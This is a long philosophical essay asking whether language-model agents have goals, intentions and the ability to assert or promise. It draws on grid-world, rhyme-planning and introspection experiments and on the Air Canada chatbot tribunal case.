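Chess programs have one obvious goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model pursues a goal in a similar way. They put GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, in a grid world. The model received a text map showing its position, the walls and a goal square, and it chose one step at a time, moving up, down, left or right. It had ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

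The researchers calculated which steps lay on a shortest path to the goal from every position, and counted how often the model chose one. It did so 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It always did so when there were no walls, but only 66.6% of the time in mazes.

The model could make these errors and still have the goal, just as a person who wants to leave a maze can take wrong turnings. Arghal and colleagues therefore tested it on altered grids that were equally difficult. They reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance, so it seems to have been responding to the route rather than, say, heading for the bottom right corner out of habit.

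They then added a key. When the model needed it to open a door on the way to the goal, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, so it could take a step that was useful only because it made a later one possible. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards it. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the model took a useless key that lay on one of them in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%), but with about a hundred pairs of runs, this difference could easily be chance.

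The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The result is awkward but manageable for an interpretationist. "It wants to reach the goal" predicts most of the steps, and "it wants to reach the goal and is drawn to keys" predicts more of them. The stance offers no obvious way to tell whether the second description adds another desire or only a bad habit.

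### Reading the map from inside

Arghal and colleagues think behaviour alone can't show what an agent's goals are, because a failure may come from lack of ability and a success may serve some other goal. So they also trained probes, like those for Othello-GPT, to read the grid from the model's activations. The better probe identified about 70% of the squares. Its reading of the walls was imprecise, but it usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

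They used these blurred maps to re-examine the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, as one would expect from an agent with the right goal and a poor map. But some of the overlap must be luck, because on an open floor two of the four directions are often equally good. The figure was highest for grids with few walls and fell to 37.4% in mazes, where fewer directions are right.

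In most conditions, the model's steps also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, which would be strange if the decoded map were the belief it acted on. The researchers' explanation was that they had taken only the single most likely position for the model and for the goal from a blurred map. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more steps than the real grid did. But allowing more candidates also makes it easier for a step to count as right.

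Another decoder tried to predict the model's next ten steps all at once. It got the first step right 41.5% of the time using activations recorded just before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5% using those recorded just afterwards. Guessing would give 25%. The earlier activations did better than the later ones at predicting the first five steps in a row, with 7.3% correct, where guessing would give 0.1%. The activations evidently carry some information about later steps. But guessing is easy to beat, since a decoder that had learned only that steps tend to repeat would do so too.

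The best test of whether the model's internal map guides its steps would be an experiment like the one on Othello-GPT, where editing the internal board changed the moves. For this model, the results were mostly negative. Replacing activations changed its choices only when the researchers replaced them in every layer at once, and only at the tokens for the grid or the token just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The evidence that the model acts as if it wanted to reach the goal is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the map guides its steps.

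### From one answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that no such search is necessary. They start from the claim that anyone can observe ChatGPT understanding and answering a question when asked for the capital of France. Their argument, which Millière and Buckner set out in more detail, goes roughly as follows.

1. People reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and the same everyday practice leads them to say, literally, that ChatGPT has answered theirs.
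2. Answering a question makes sense only as part of a network of mental states. Whoever answers must understand the question, believe something about it and intend to reply.
3. So whatever justifies saying that ChatGPT answers questions also justifies saying that it has beliefs and intentions.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans," in a passage quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026). They deny that this conclusion presupposes functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role.

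They also respond well to bad arguments for the other side. Critics often show that a language model predicts text, but this doesn't establish that it is "just" a text predictor, any more than playing basketball makes Michael Jordan just a basketball player. Nor do the silly mistakes that other critics point to show that a model has no mind, since children make things up and walk off in the middle of a conversation, and nobody infers that they have no minds.

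The positive argument is easier to resist. In the everyday sense of the word, a pocket calculator answers "What is 17 times 23?", but hardly anyone thinks it intends to reply. If ChatGPT answers only in this thin sense, the first step is true but the second doesn't apply. If "answer" already means an intentional reply, then saying that ChatGPT has answered assumes much of what the argument is meant to prove. Cappelen and Dever would say that we recognise a human answer without first checking for an intention, so it is unfair to demand that check for ChatGPT. That seems right about ordinary life, but with humans we have plenty of independent reason to expect an intention, and *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* accepts that people's judgments about chatbots reflect a habit of treating them as human.

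An opponent can also reject the network and hold that a system might have some of these states without the rest. Cappelen and Dever call this opponent the atomist. On this view, a chatbot might represent Paris as the capital of France but have no desires. Even someone who accepts the network can argue that answering requires intentions, that there are good grounds to doubt ChatGPT has any, and that it therefore has not really answered. Both sides then agree that answering requires intentions, so the dispute depends on whether there is better support for the observation that ChatGPT answers or for the doubt that it has intentions.

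### Does the same agent turn up twice?

Goldstein and Levinstein have a similar doubt about language models. Desires are supposed to explain why someone takes many different means to the same end, but a small change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave quite differently. They regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that these models have beliefs and desires. The grid-world agent behaved consistently when the researchers turned its map around, but that is a different test from rewording its instructions.

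They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to beat you at chess and another, the next day, wants to write you a poem. This has some appeal because attributing goals often works within a conversation. Taken too far, however, it would mean the stance could never fail, since one could explain any change of behaviour by positing a new agent. Alternatively, a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation, with models sometimes saying things they don't believe. This reply can be tested, because a model with this goal should change its answers when the user's wishes change but not when only the phrasing does.

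Games offer better evidence of planning than isolated answers. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments by Mei and colleagues (2024) on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. ChatGPT running GPT-3 tended to offer more after it had played the responder. With GPT-4 the offer didn't change, but the model asked for less as responder after it had played the proposer. Earlier play affected later choices, as one would expect from a player that considers the other side's position, but the effect might also come from the different text in the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein find such results suggestive but not decisive.

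Coding agents make a stronger case, since they break a task into parts, run tests and change their approach when a test fails. They often write out a plan and follow it. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a user sets the agent's goal, that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and that training may leave a patchwork of tendencies instead of an ordered set of goals. The last objection is the most serious. The first doesn't rule out intention, since a courier also gets her destinations from somebody else and still intends to reach them. The second doesn't apply to every agent, since *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes language agents with memory systems that carry past experience into new tasks.

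### What a goal adds to a function

A thermostat, a heart and a chess program can all work well or badly, but a heart has a function without having a goal. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) asks what distinguishes having a goal from only having a function. He is looking for minimal agency, which doesn't require reflection or emotion, and begins with a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske.

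Dretske's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird comes to peck in that state because pecking then brings food. On Dretske's theory, the pecking is an action because the bird *learned* to produce it in response to a state that indicates pellets. A thermostat's response doesn't count as an action on this theory, because its makers wired it in.

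Butlin thinks the test is too easy. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into a thousand categories, also learned to respond to internal patterns that indicate, say, pandas, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. In training, it received a picture, gave a label and was corrected. Its label had no effect on which picture came next, so it never had occasion to produce an output for the sake of its later effects.

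DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels and the score, did. For each situation *s* and action *a* it keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the total score it can expect after taking that action. When it has acted, it corrects the estimate in proportion to the error

R + γQ(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*),

where R is the change in score, *s′* is the new situation, *a′* is the best action there, and γ is a number that makes later points count for less. Suppose that moving left scores nothing and DQN had valued it at 2, but the move brings a target worth an estimated 10 into range. With γ at 0.9 the error is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so DQN raises its estimate for moving left. In time it moves left *because* of what this makes possible. For Butlin, this sensitivity to the instrumental value of outputs is what makes DQN an agent.

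Applied to the systems above, Dennett's test and Butlin's give rather different results.

| System | Does the intentional stance predict it? | Is it an agent by Butlin's criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Trivially | No, it hasn't learned its response |
| Chess lookup table | Yes | No, someone else compiled the moves |
| Hand-written chess program | Yes | No, though it looks ahead |
| AlexNet | It adds little | No, it learned each response in isolation |
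| DQN | Yes | Yes |
| Model trained only to predict text | Within a conversation, at best | Probably not |
| Grid-world agent | Largely, apart from the keys | Probably, given its later training |

The hand-written chess program is a difficult case for Butlin because it chooses moves for their consequences and fails to count as an agent only because people wrote its method, rather than the program learning it. Dennett had asked Dretske why learning should matter when evolution or design could produce the same arrangement. Butlin grants that the learning requirement needs more defence than he gives it.

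Language models fall on both sides of his line. A model that learns only to predict the next word resembles AlexNet, because the training text determines what comes next regardless of the model's prediction. The forum post *instrumentality makes agents agenty* makes a similar point: such a model has no apparent incentive to do anything whose benefit lies beyond the current prediction. Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks changes this, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS-20B. *Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for instrumental structure in models' preferences, using scenarios in which one starting point might have a 70% chance of a good outcome and another 20%. The models' preferences between starting points increasingly matched their likely outcomes. But a stated preference is weaker evidence than an action chosen for its effects.

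Butlin accepts that many language agents are agents, but he thinks that having desires requires more, because part of a desire's function is to motivate action in combination with beliefs. In a 1981 experiment, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar and then, away from the lever, made the sugar unpleasant by pairing it with illness. Back at the lever, the rats pressed less, even though pressing no longer produced any sugar for them to taste. They seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with what they now felt about sugar. DQN can't do this, because its single number for each action mixes how the game works with how good the result is. If hitting a target began to lose points, DQN would keep shooting until it had lost enough of them to revise its estimates. By contrast, Butlin thinks that systems that use a model of their environment to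 search ahead can act for reasons.

The grid-world agent is more flexible than DQN in that it takes a different route when the goal square is moved, without further training. It is harder to say whether it has a desire to reach the square. Its instructions specify the goal, and its activations encode a rough map and some of its next few steps, but nobody has yet found a state in it that functions as a desire to get there.

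## A model that plans its rhymes: looking for intentions inside the system

Wanting to reach a square is different from intending to reach it. A person can want to spend August in Wales and also in Greece, but she can't sensibly intend to do both. The American philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory on this difference in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Davidson had explained actions by beliefs and desires, and Bratman thought this left out what an intention does between deciding and acting.

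Suppose she decides on Wales. She stops comparing the two places, and she doesn't start again every morning, though she might if the cottage burned down. She now has to find out about trains. When a friend invites her to a wedding in Athens on the tenth, she declines. On Bratman's theory, then, an intention does four things:

1. It settles a question that was open.
2. It persists, and the agent doesn't reconsider it without a reason.
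3. It directs means, because the agent goes on to work out how to carry it out.
4. It excludes options that are incompatible with it.

This checklist describes an intention by its functional role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, without mentioning consciousness or brains. In 1972 the philosopher David Lewis compared identifying mental states this way to a detective's speech in a country house. The detective says that X, Y and Z carried out a murder and describes what each of them did, and the guests then realise that the description fits Plum, Peacock and Mustard. Lewis thought that everyday psychology is a similar story about beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these are whatever states fit the story closely enough. Someone who follows Lewis therefore has to find a state inside the system that plays the role of an intention, whereas an interpretationist needs to look only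 at behaviour. The best way to check whether a state plays that role is to change it and see what happens.

### The carrot and the rabbit

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked inside a model as it wrote a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that internal states for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise. A program that produces one token at a time could write most of the line without regard to the rhyme and choose a rhyming word only at the end.

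Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, made up of 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. They then diagrammed which features strengthened which others to produce a particular output. The substitute copies the original imperfectly, so they treated the diagram as a hypothesis and tested it by turning features up or down in the original model.

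When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model tended to end the line on "habit" instead. The words before it changed too, and the comparison disappeared, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". In the diagram, the "rabbit" features at the line break strengthened features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". The researchers also strengthened a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem, and the model wrote a line ending in "green". Doing the same at other tokens had no effect on the last word.

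The researchers then inserted "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, it would normally have written about a peaceful night. With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" inserted, it wrote about the moon lighting the path of a lone white rabbit. The researchers list a line ending in "a timid hare" among the successes, so the inserted state may have represented the animal as much as the word.

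Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at. They don't know whether their tool missed the features in the other poems or the model didn't plan those rhymes. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. These cases show that the model sometimes plans its rhymes, but not how often.

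### Rhymes in 23 other models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, objected that the evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders can't inspect. They tested 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines rhyming with "pain", subtracted the average for lines rhyming with "sick", and added the difference to the activations at the end of a new line rhyming with "sick". Most models then rhymed the next line with "pain" about as often as they would normally have rhymed it with "sick". Only the models weakest at rhyming did much worse.

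To find out whether the middle of the line led up to the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the final word and had each model finish what was left, for example "And stood for years, enduring every". All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, even though the prompt no longer showed that there was a rhyme to complete. A similar test used questions whose answers take either "a" or "an". When the researchers pushed a model toward an answer beginning with a consonant, it wrote "an" less often, so the coming noun affected the article before it.

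Part of this has a simpler explanation. The method worked on every model at the last word of the first line, but it had a pronounced effect at the line break in only a few, such as Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The last word of a line naturally carries information about its own sound, so changing that information may alter the model's record of what it has to rhyme with rather than any choice of what to write. The model does use this information before it reaches the rhyme, which Maar and colleagues call planning, but it need not have picked a word by then.

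They also discuss an argument by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) that a system which spends the same time on every token can't be reasoning in a principled way. They reply that rhyming needs only simple, heuristic planning, and that people plan their sentences this way too. That seems right, but it also limits what the result can show, because planning in this sense can't be very demanding if a model with a billion parameters can do it.

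### "Did you mean to say that?"

Anscombe would have cared less about the features than about what the writer of the line knew, without observation, about what it was doing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, who was also first author on the rhyme study, asked several Claude models something close to her question "Why?"

A user can write the start of a model's reply, which the model then treats as part of its own turn. He used this to test the model by showing it a sentence, asking what word came to mind, and filling in a random word such as "bread" as its answer. He then asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically said it was an accident.

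Lindsey then reran the exchange, but added the pattern of activity for "bread" to the model's activations for the original sentence, before the answer. The model now tended to say it had meant the word, and it made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. In one case the explanation was so strange that the model retreated from it.

Lindsey found that, across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often after he inserted the matching concept than after he inserted a random one, provided that he used layers slightly past the middle of the network. Inserting the matching concept later, while the model was processing the question about whether it had meant the word, did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its states from before the word appeared. The drop was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many of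 the older models.

The success rate of about 20% that people often quote from the study comes from a different experiment, in which Lindsey told the model that he might insert a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Opus 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept at that rate, and the commercial models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an insertion.

The test with "bread" captures something of Anscombe's idea. The conversation was the same each time, so the model could not have given both answers by reading it. But Lindsey suggests that the model checks the word in its answer against its stored prediction of what it would say, and Anscombe did not think that people know their intentions by comparing what they did with an earlier state. She also distinguished "I am going to be sick", which is normally a prediction, from "I am going for a walk", which normally expresses an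 intention, and the model's stored state might be either.

The made-up explanations count less against agency than they seem to. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. A model's inability to describe its own workings doesn't rule out agency either. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do, but their tracing showed one pathway estimating the sum and another working out the last digit. People don't know how their brains add either. Anscombe's question is about the agent's reason, not the underlying mechanism, and "bread came to mind because you mentioned a kitchen" is a bad answer because the real cause was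 Lindsey's intervention.

### Later tests of the introspection result

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* lists several of its own limitations. Lindsey used only one or a few prompts for each experiment, models never encounter inserted concepts in training, and an inserted pattern may carry meaning for the model beyond the word he took it from. He also did not show directly that a model represents its own state rather than merely being affected by it.

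Research in 2026 has mostly supported the basic effects but disputed what they mean. In the closest follow-up to the "bread" test, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), researchers had a model answer a question on a topic of its choice, then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. When they replaced its stored activations for the question with those from a prompt that asked for a specific topic, such as haggis, the model wrongly reported that someone else had begun its answer. When someone else really had written the opening, they swapped in activations that matched it, and the model did not report this. These results seem to be fairly solid evidence that the model compares its stored state with its output.

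Later work has raised more doubts about the other experiment. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the detection of inserted concepts in an open model with 32 billion parameters. But Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that the result depended heavily on the prompt. They still found some introspection beyond what their controls could explain, but concluded that models can detect that something is odd without being able to tell what it is. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that the detection is accurate but asks whether the model is doing anything more than sensing an irregularity and putting it into words.

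Lederman and Mahowald's criticism applies less to the "bread" test, where it mattered which concept Lindsey inserted, but the question about irregularity applies to both tests. A model could detect that "bread" doesn't fit its earlier state without representing that state as something it had meant to do, much as a spell-checker flags a word without representing what the writer intended.

### Williams's five marks

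Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, examined the rhyme study in "Intention-like representations in language models?". He explained in a 2026 interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that he looks for five marks of intention. Two of them, commitment and planning, come largely from Bratman and cover the checklist above. The others are directive function, distality (an intention can concern the distant future) and abstraction (it can leave the details open).

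Directive function is easiest to see in an example of Anscombe's. A man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If the man has butter on his list but takes margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. An intention is like the shopper's list, and a belief is like the detective's record.

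The "rabbit" state at the line break looks like an item on a shopping list, because changing it changes what the model writes. Williams thinks the case is more complicated if a state's function depends on what it was selected for, as in the frog example. The first stage of training may have selected the "rabbit" state for guessing what a poet would write next, which is a task like the detective's. Later training rewards the model for text it produces itself, which could give the same state a directive function. Williams concludes that the answer may differ between language models.

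He also considers a kind of state that Eric Todd and colleagues found by giving models word pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old". They extracted a pattern of activity that seemed to represent the task of finding opposites. When they inserted this pattern into a model that was given only the word "common", the model answered "rare". This state does well on abstraction because it works for any word that has an opposite.

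Williams finds that the rhyme features resemble intentions fairly closely in planning and least in commitment. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, and both influence the words that follow. The program then picks each token partly at random, so even if the model's state favours one ending, another run from the same state might produce the other. He concludes that language models have states that resemble intentions in some respects but not in others, and that there may be no clear yes-or-no answer to whether they have intentions. In another paper, whose abstract is on PhilPeople, he and five colleagues go further, arguing that at least some generative models may have all three kinds of intention that philosophers have required of artists.

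Scored on Bratman's checklist, with directive function added, the rhyme study does better than the "bread" test, which was about something else.

| What an intention does | Rhyme study | "Bread" test |
|---|---|---|
| Brings about what it represents | Yes, though its function depends on training | Not tested, since Lindsey supplied the word |
| Settles a question | The rhyme, perhaps, but not the word | Not tested |
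| Persists | For one line | Into the next turn of the conversation |
| Directs means | Yes, it changes the words on the way | No, the answer is a single word |
| Excludes incompatible options | Poorly | Partly, in that the model disowns a word that doesn't match |

The rhyme study scores poorly on exclusion. If the model intended to rhyme with "light", that intention should have ruled out a line ending in "green", but the model wrote one anyway. One could answer that the researchers forced the word on the model, and that a person under hypnosis might not do any better.

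### Whether one line is long enough

Something that lasts for only seven words could still be a commitment, since a person can intend to snap her fingers and do it a second later. The bigger problem is that two endings remain open, whereas Bratman's planner has picked one.

Bratman described a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The man knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both. If he hits one, Bratman says, he hits it intentionally, but he had not intended to hit that particular target. Otherwise, by the same reasoning, he would also have intended to hit the other, and he knew he couldn't do both. On this view, someone can do a thing intentionally without settling on it beforehand, as long as they intend something suitably related. The model might similarly have settled on rhyming with "grab it" while "rabbit" and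 "habit" were both still candidates. The diagram from the rhyme study fits this, since features for the rhyme activate the candidate words.

Persistence is harder to defend. Once a language model has computed its activations for a token, they stay fixed, and the model can use them when it processes later tokens. Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect in Gemma2 9B to two components that draw on the end of the first line throughout the second. So the state at the line break persists because nothing can alter it, whereas the woman who is going to Wales could change her mind and doesn't. Testing for her kind of stability would require interrupting the model in the middle of a line, which neither experiment did. A model with that stability should drop "rabbit" if the user says that the poem mustn't mention animals, and keep it if the user remarks on the weather.

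### Calling a vector an intention

Researchers name the patterns they find, and a name can make a result seem stronger than it is. *Intention Collapse* (2026) calls a model's whole internal state before its first token an "intention" and proposes ways to measure it. Every language model has such a state whenever it runs, even on gibberish, so under this definition no experiment could show that a model lacks intentions.

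The functional method is supposed to prevent this by defining the role first and calling a state an intention only if it plays that role. In the rhyme study, the researchers labelled their features before they measured the effects of changing them. The "green" feature also shows why a label isn't enough. It is active when the word "green" appears in many kinds of text, even misspelled, but turning it up changed how the line ended only when the researchers did so at the line break. If anything here is an intention, it is that feature's activity at that point in the poem, not the vector by itself.

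*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that methods which match internal states to beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile without evidence from behaviour. The altered lines in the rhyme study are evidence of this kind, but they come from only one kind of task. A single intention leads Bratman's planner to turn down a wedding invitation, buy a ticket and pack a raincoat, but nobody has shown that "rabbit" at the line break affects anything except the line that follows.

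Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have the right kind. The rhyme study does not refute them. A state that steers a line towards "rabbit" may be an intention to write a word, or something close to one. But a communicative intention in Grice's sense is aimed at a hearer or reader, and the couplet experiments did not test for one.

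## The Air Canada chatbot: whether a machine can assert or promise

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. Moffatt needed a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people who have to travel because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's reply, customers who "have already travelled" could still get the lower fare if they sent in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". This was wrong. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, where the policy excluded claims made after the trip.

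Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day for $794.98 and, a few days later, a ticket home for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the difference on 17 November and was still writing to the airline in February. A representative then admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline didn't pay the difference.

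British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute, a small claim, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was, in his words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and he called this a remarkable submission. He wrote that although a chatbot is interactive, it is still part of the website, and the airline is responsible for all the information there. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

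The lawyer Barry Sookman, in a 2024 comment titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described the decision as an incremental step because earlier law already dealt with people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance. Air Canada's chatbot may have been such a tool. The airline did not tell the tribunal how it worked, and Moffatt used it nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee probably wrote the sentence about the 90 days if the chatbot matched questions to stored replies, but perhaps nobody wrote it if the chatbot was a language model.

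The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished the animator of a statement, who produces the words, from the author, who chooses them, and the principal, whose position they express. When a press secretary reads out a speechwriter's statement, the president is the principal. The chatbot on Air Canada's website was the animator, and the author is unknown. Moffatt and Air Canada were in effect arguing about whether the airline was the principal.

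### Truth, rightness and sincerity

Habermas's three validity claims give different results for the chatbot's sentence. Its claim to truth fails, because the airline did not accept applications after travel. But a false statement is still a statement. Rivers made two ten-dollar errors when he worked out the damages, both at Moffatt's expense (the fares, fees and taxes he lists give $670.88), and the incorrect total he gave was still a statement.

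A statement about an airline's refund policy is also unusual because the airline can make it true by paying the refund. Moffatt could reasonably take the chatbot's statement as both a report of the policy and something like a promise to apply it. The chatbot has no money to refund, but neither does a ticket clerk, who can still commit the airline because it has authorised her to deal with customers. Whether the chatbot could commit the airline depends on its standing, which falls under the claim to rightness.

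Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website to answer questions like Moffatt's, so a customer could reasonably assume it had the standing to answer them. The airline challenged this assumption in part of its defence, saying that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers asked why the page titled "Bereavement travel" should be more trustworthy than the chatbot, and why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

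The claim to sincerity is much harder to apply, because nothing the chatbot did afterwards could have shown that it meant what it said. The airline could have shown its own sincerity by paying the refund. But Rivers didn't need to decide whether anyone was sincere, because he treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which doesn't require proof of what the speaker believed. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that its representation was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the representation, and that this caused a loss.

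The tribunal did not treat the sentence as a promise either. Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put people where they would have been without it, whereas damages for a broken promise usually put them where they would have been if the promise had been kept. Here, apart from the slips in the arithmetic, the tribunal awarded the same sum as it would have for a broken promise.

### Monti's two arguments

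Monti thinks that chatbots do not raise validity claims at all, whether or not their sentences are true. He borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction between knowing a language (competence) and using it (performance). Habermas had extended the idea to communicative competence, the ability to address other people and reach an understanding with them. In Monti's view, chatbots have the performance without the full competence. Their sentences about the world are only statistically related to what people wrote in the training texts. They also have no part in the social relationships that make a remark appropriate or inappropriate, and no inner life that a claim to sincerity could refer to.

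He gives two arguments that they are not communicative agents either. The first is that they have no lifeworld of their own. People learn to give and accept reasons by growing up among others, and so come to recognise one another as responsible for what they say. A language model trains on text by people who had such lives, but it has not had one itself. The second argument is that communicative agents can reflect on the norms they follow and change them. Developers set the rules for a chatbot, often without telling its users what they are. If the developers ban certain words, Monti says, the chatbot cannot use them, contest the ban or revise it.

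Some of these premises depend on how present systems are built, and Monti says in the first argument that he is discussing current ones. An airline could connect its chatbot to the database of fare rules so that the chatbot checks each answer before displaying it. Its claims about refunds would then have a source other than old text. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, relies on another such premise, that language models can't learn causal relations. He also argues that understanding other minds requires a causal theory and that speech acts require an understanding of other minds. Even if text alone can't teach causal relations, a system that acts and observes the results may be able to learn some of them.

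Whether a machine can revise norms is also partly a matter of design. A language model can already write a criticism of a rule, and its developers decide whether the criticism can lead to any change. A call-centre worker who reads from a script cannot rewrite it either, but she can tell the customer that the rule is stupid, take it up with her union or resign, and she has her own reasons for doing so. It is not obvious that better engineering would give a machine such reasons, or a childhood among people who treated it as one of them. Monti states the point about an inner life more than he argues for it, and no one has a reliable test for whether a machine has one.

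Monti also considers chatbots that could explain their output, for instance by showing which training sources most influenced it. He thinks this would bring them closer to a real exchange of reasons, because users could examine and dispute the explanation, but it would not give the chatbots a lifeworld. The Air Canada chatbot's reply pointed to a source, the page on bereavement travel, which contradicted it. A human adviser who noticed the contradiction would have had to withdraw either the reply or the reference to the page.

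### Commitments that nobody owns

In *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them (For Now)* (2024), Reto Gubelmann argues that using language almost always means acting, that acting requires intentions, and that only autonomous organisms have intentions. A language model, on his view, is a mechanism that runs for other people's purposes. He adds "for now" because he sees the way these networks organise themselves as a first step towards autonomy.

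Gubelmann is more generous about meaning. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) explains that he thinks words get their meaning from a community's norms for using them, and that these norms leave traces in text that a model can learn. It seems to follow that a model could learn what counts as a promise without being able to make one. This is plausible, but the requirement that a speaker be an organism looks too strict, since it would also rule out promises by companies. Gubelmann could answer that a company promises only through the people who work for it.

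Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be morally responsible because they don't own any commitments. To own a commitment, an agent must have states that mean something to it and must be able to recognise its actions as its own. Someone who promised to phone but forgot can later realise this and apologise or explain. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning, not making a mistake of its own, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model that gets something wrong.

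The title refers to the partly random step in which a program picks each token. If Air Canada's chatbot was a language model, the next customer with the same question might have got the right answer. Keshet argues that such variation isn't a choice between answers, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an action. That seems right. A person who decides by tossing a coin is responsible because she chose to toss it and to go by the result.

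The rest of the argument is weaker. Keshet describes how a model computes the next token and infers that statistics, not reasons, govern its output. That doesn't follow, just as a description of people's neurons wouldn't show that reasons don't govern what they say. He also says that developers use sampling only after training. This is true of the first stage of training but not of reinforcement learning, which uses answers sampled from the model. In reply to Dennett, he says that successful prediction doesn't show that a system's beliefs mean anything to the system itself. Dennett would deny that there is any further fact about what beliefs mean to the one who holds them, even for people.

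Keshet's best example is a model that in one conversation generates the claim that people ought to keep their promises, in another generates a justification for breaking them, and has no way to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, but someone can usually point this out to them and expect them to do something about it.

Iwan Williams, who looked for marks of intention in the rhyme study, and Tim Bayne take a more conciliatory view in *Chatting with Bots* (2024). They take both the case for chatbot assertion and the objections to it seriously, and they consider two compromises. One treats the chatbot as a proxy that speaks for somebody else, and the other treats conversations with it as a kind of fiction. Mallory (2023) defends a version of the second, in which users engage in make-believe with a chatbot and can still learn from it, much as they learn from a measuring device.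 Make-believe is an odd description of what Moffatt was doing, since he was trying to find out what a flight would cost.

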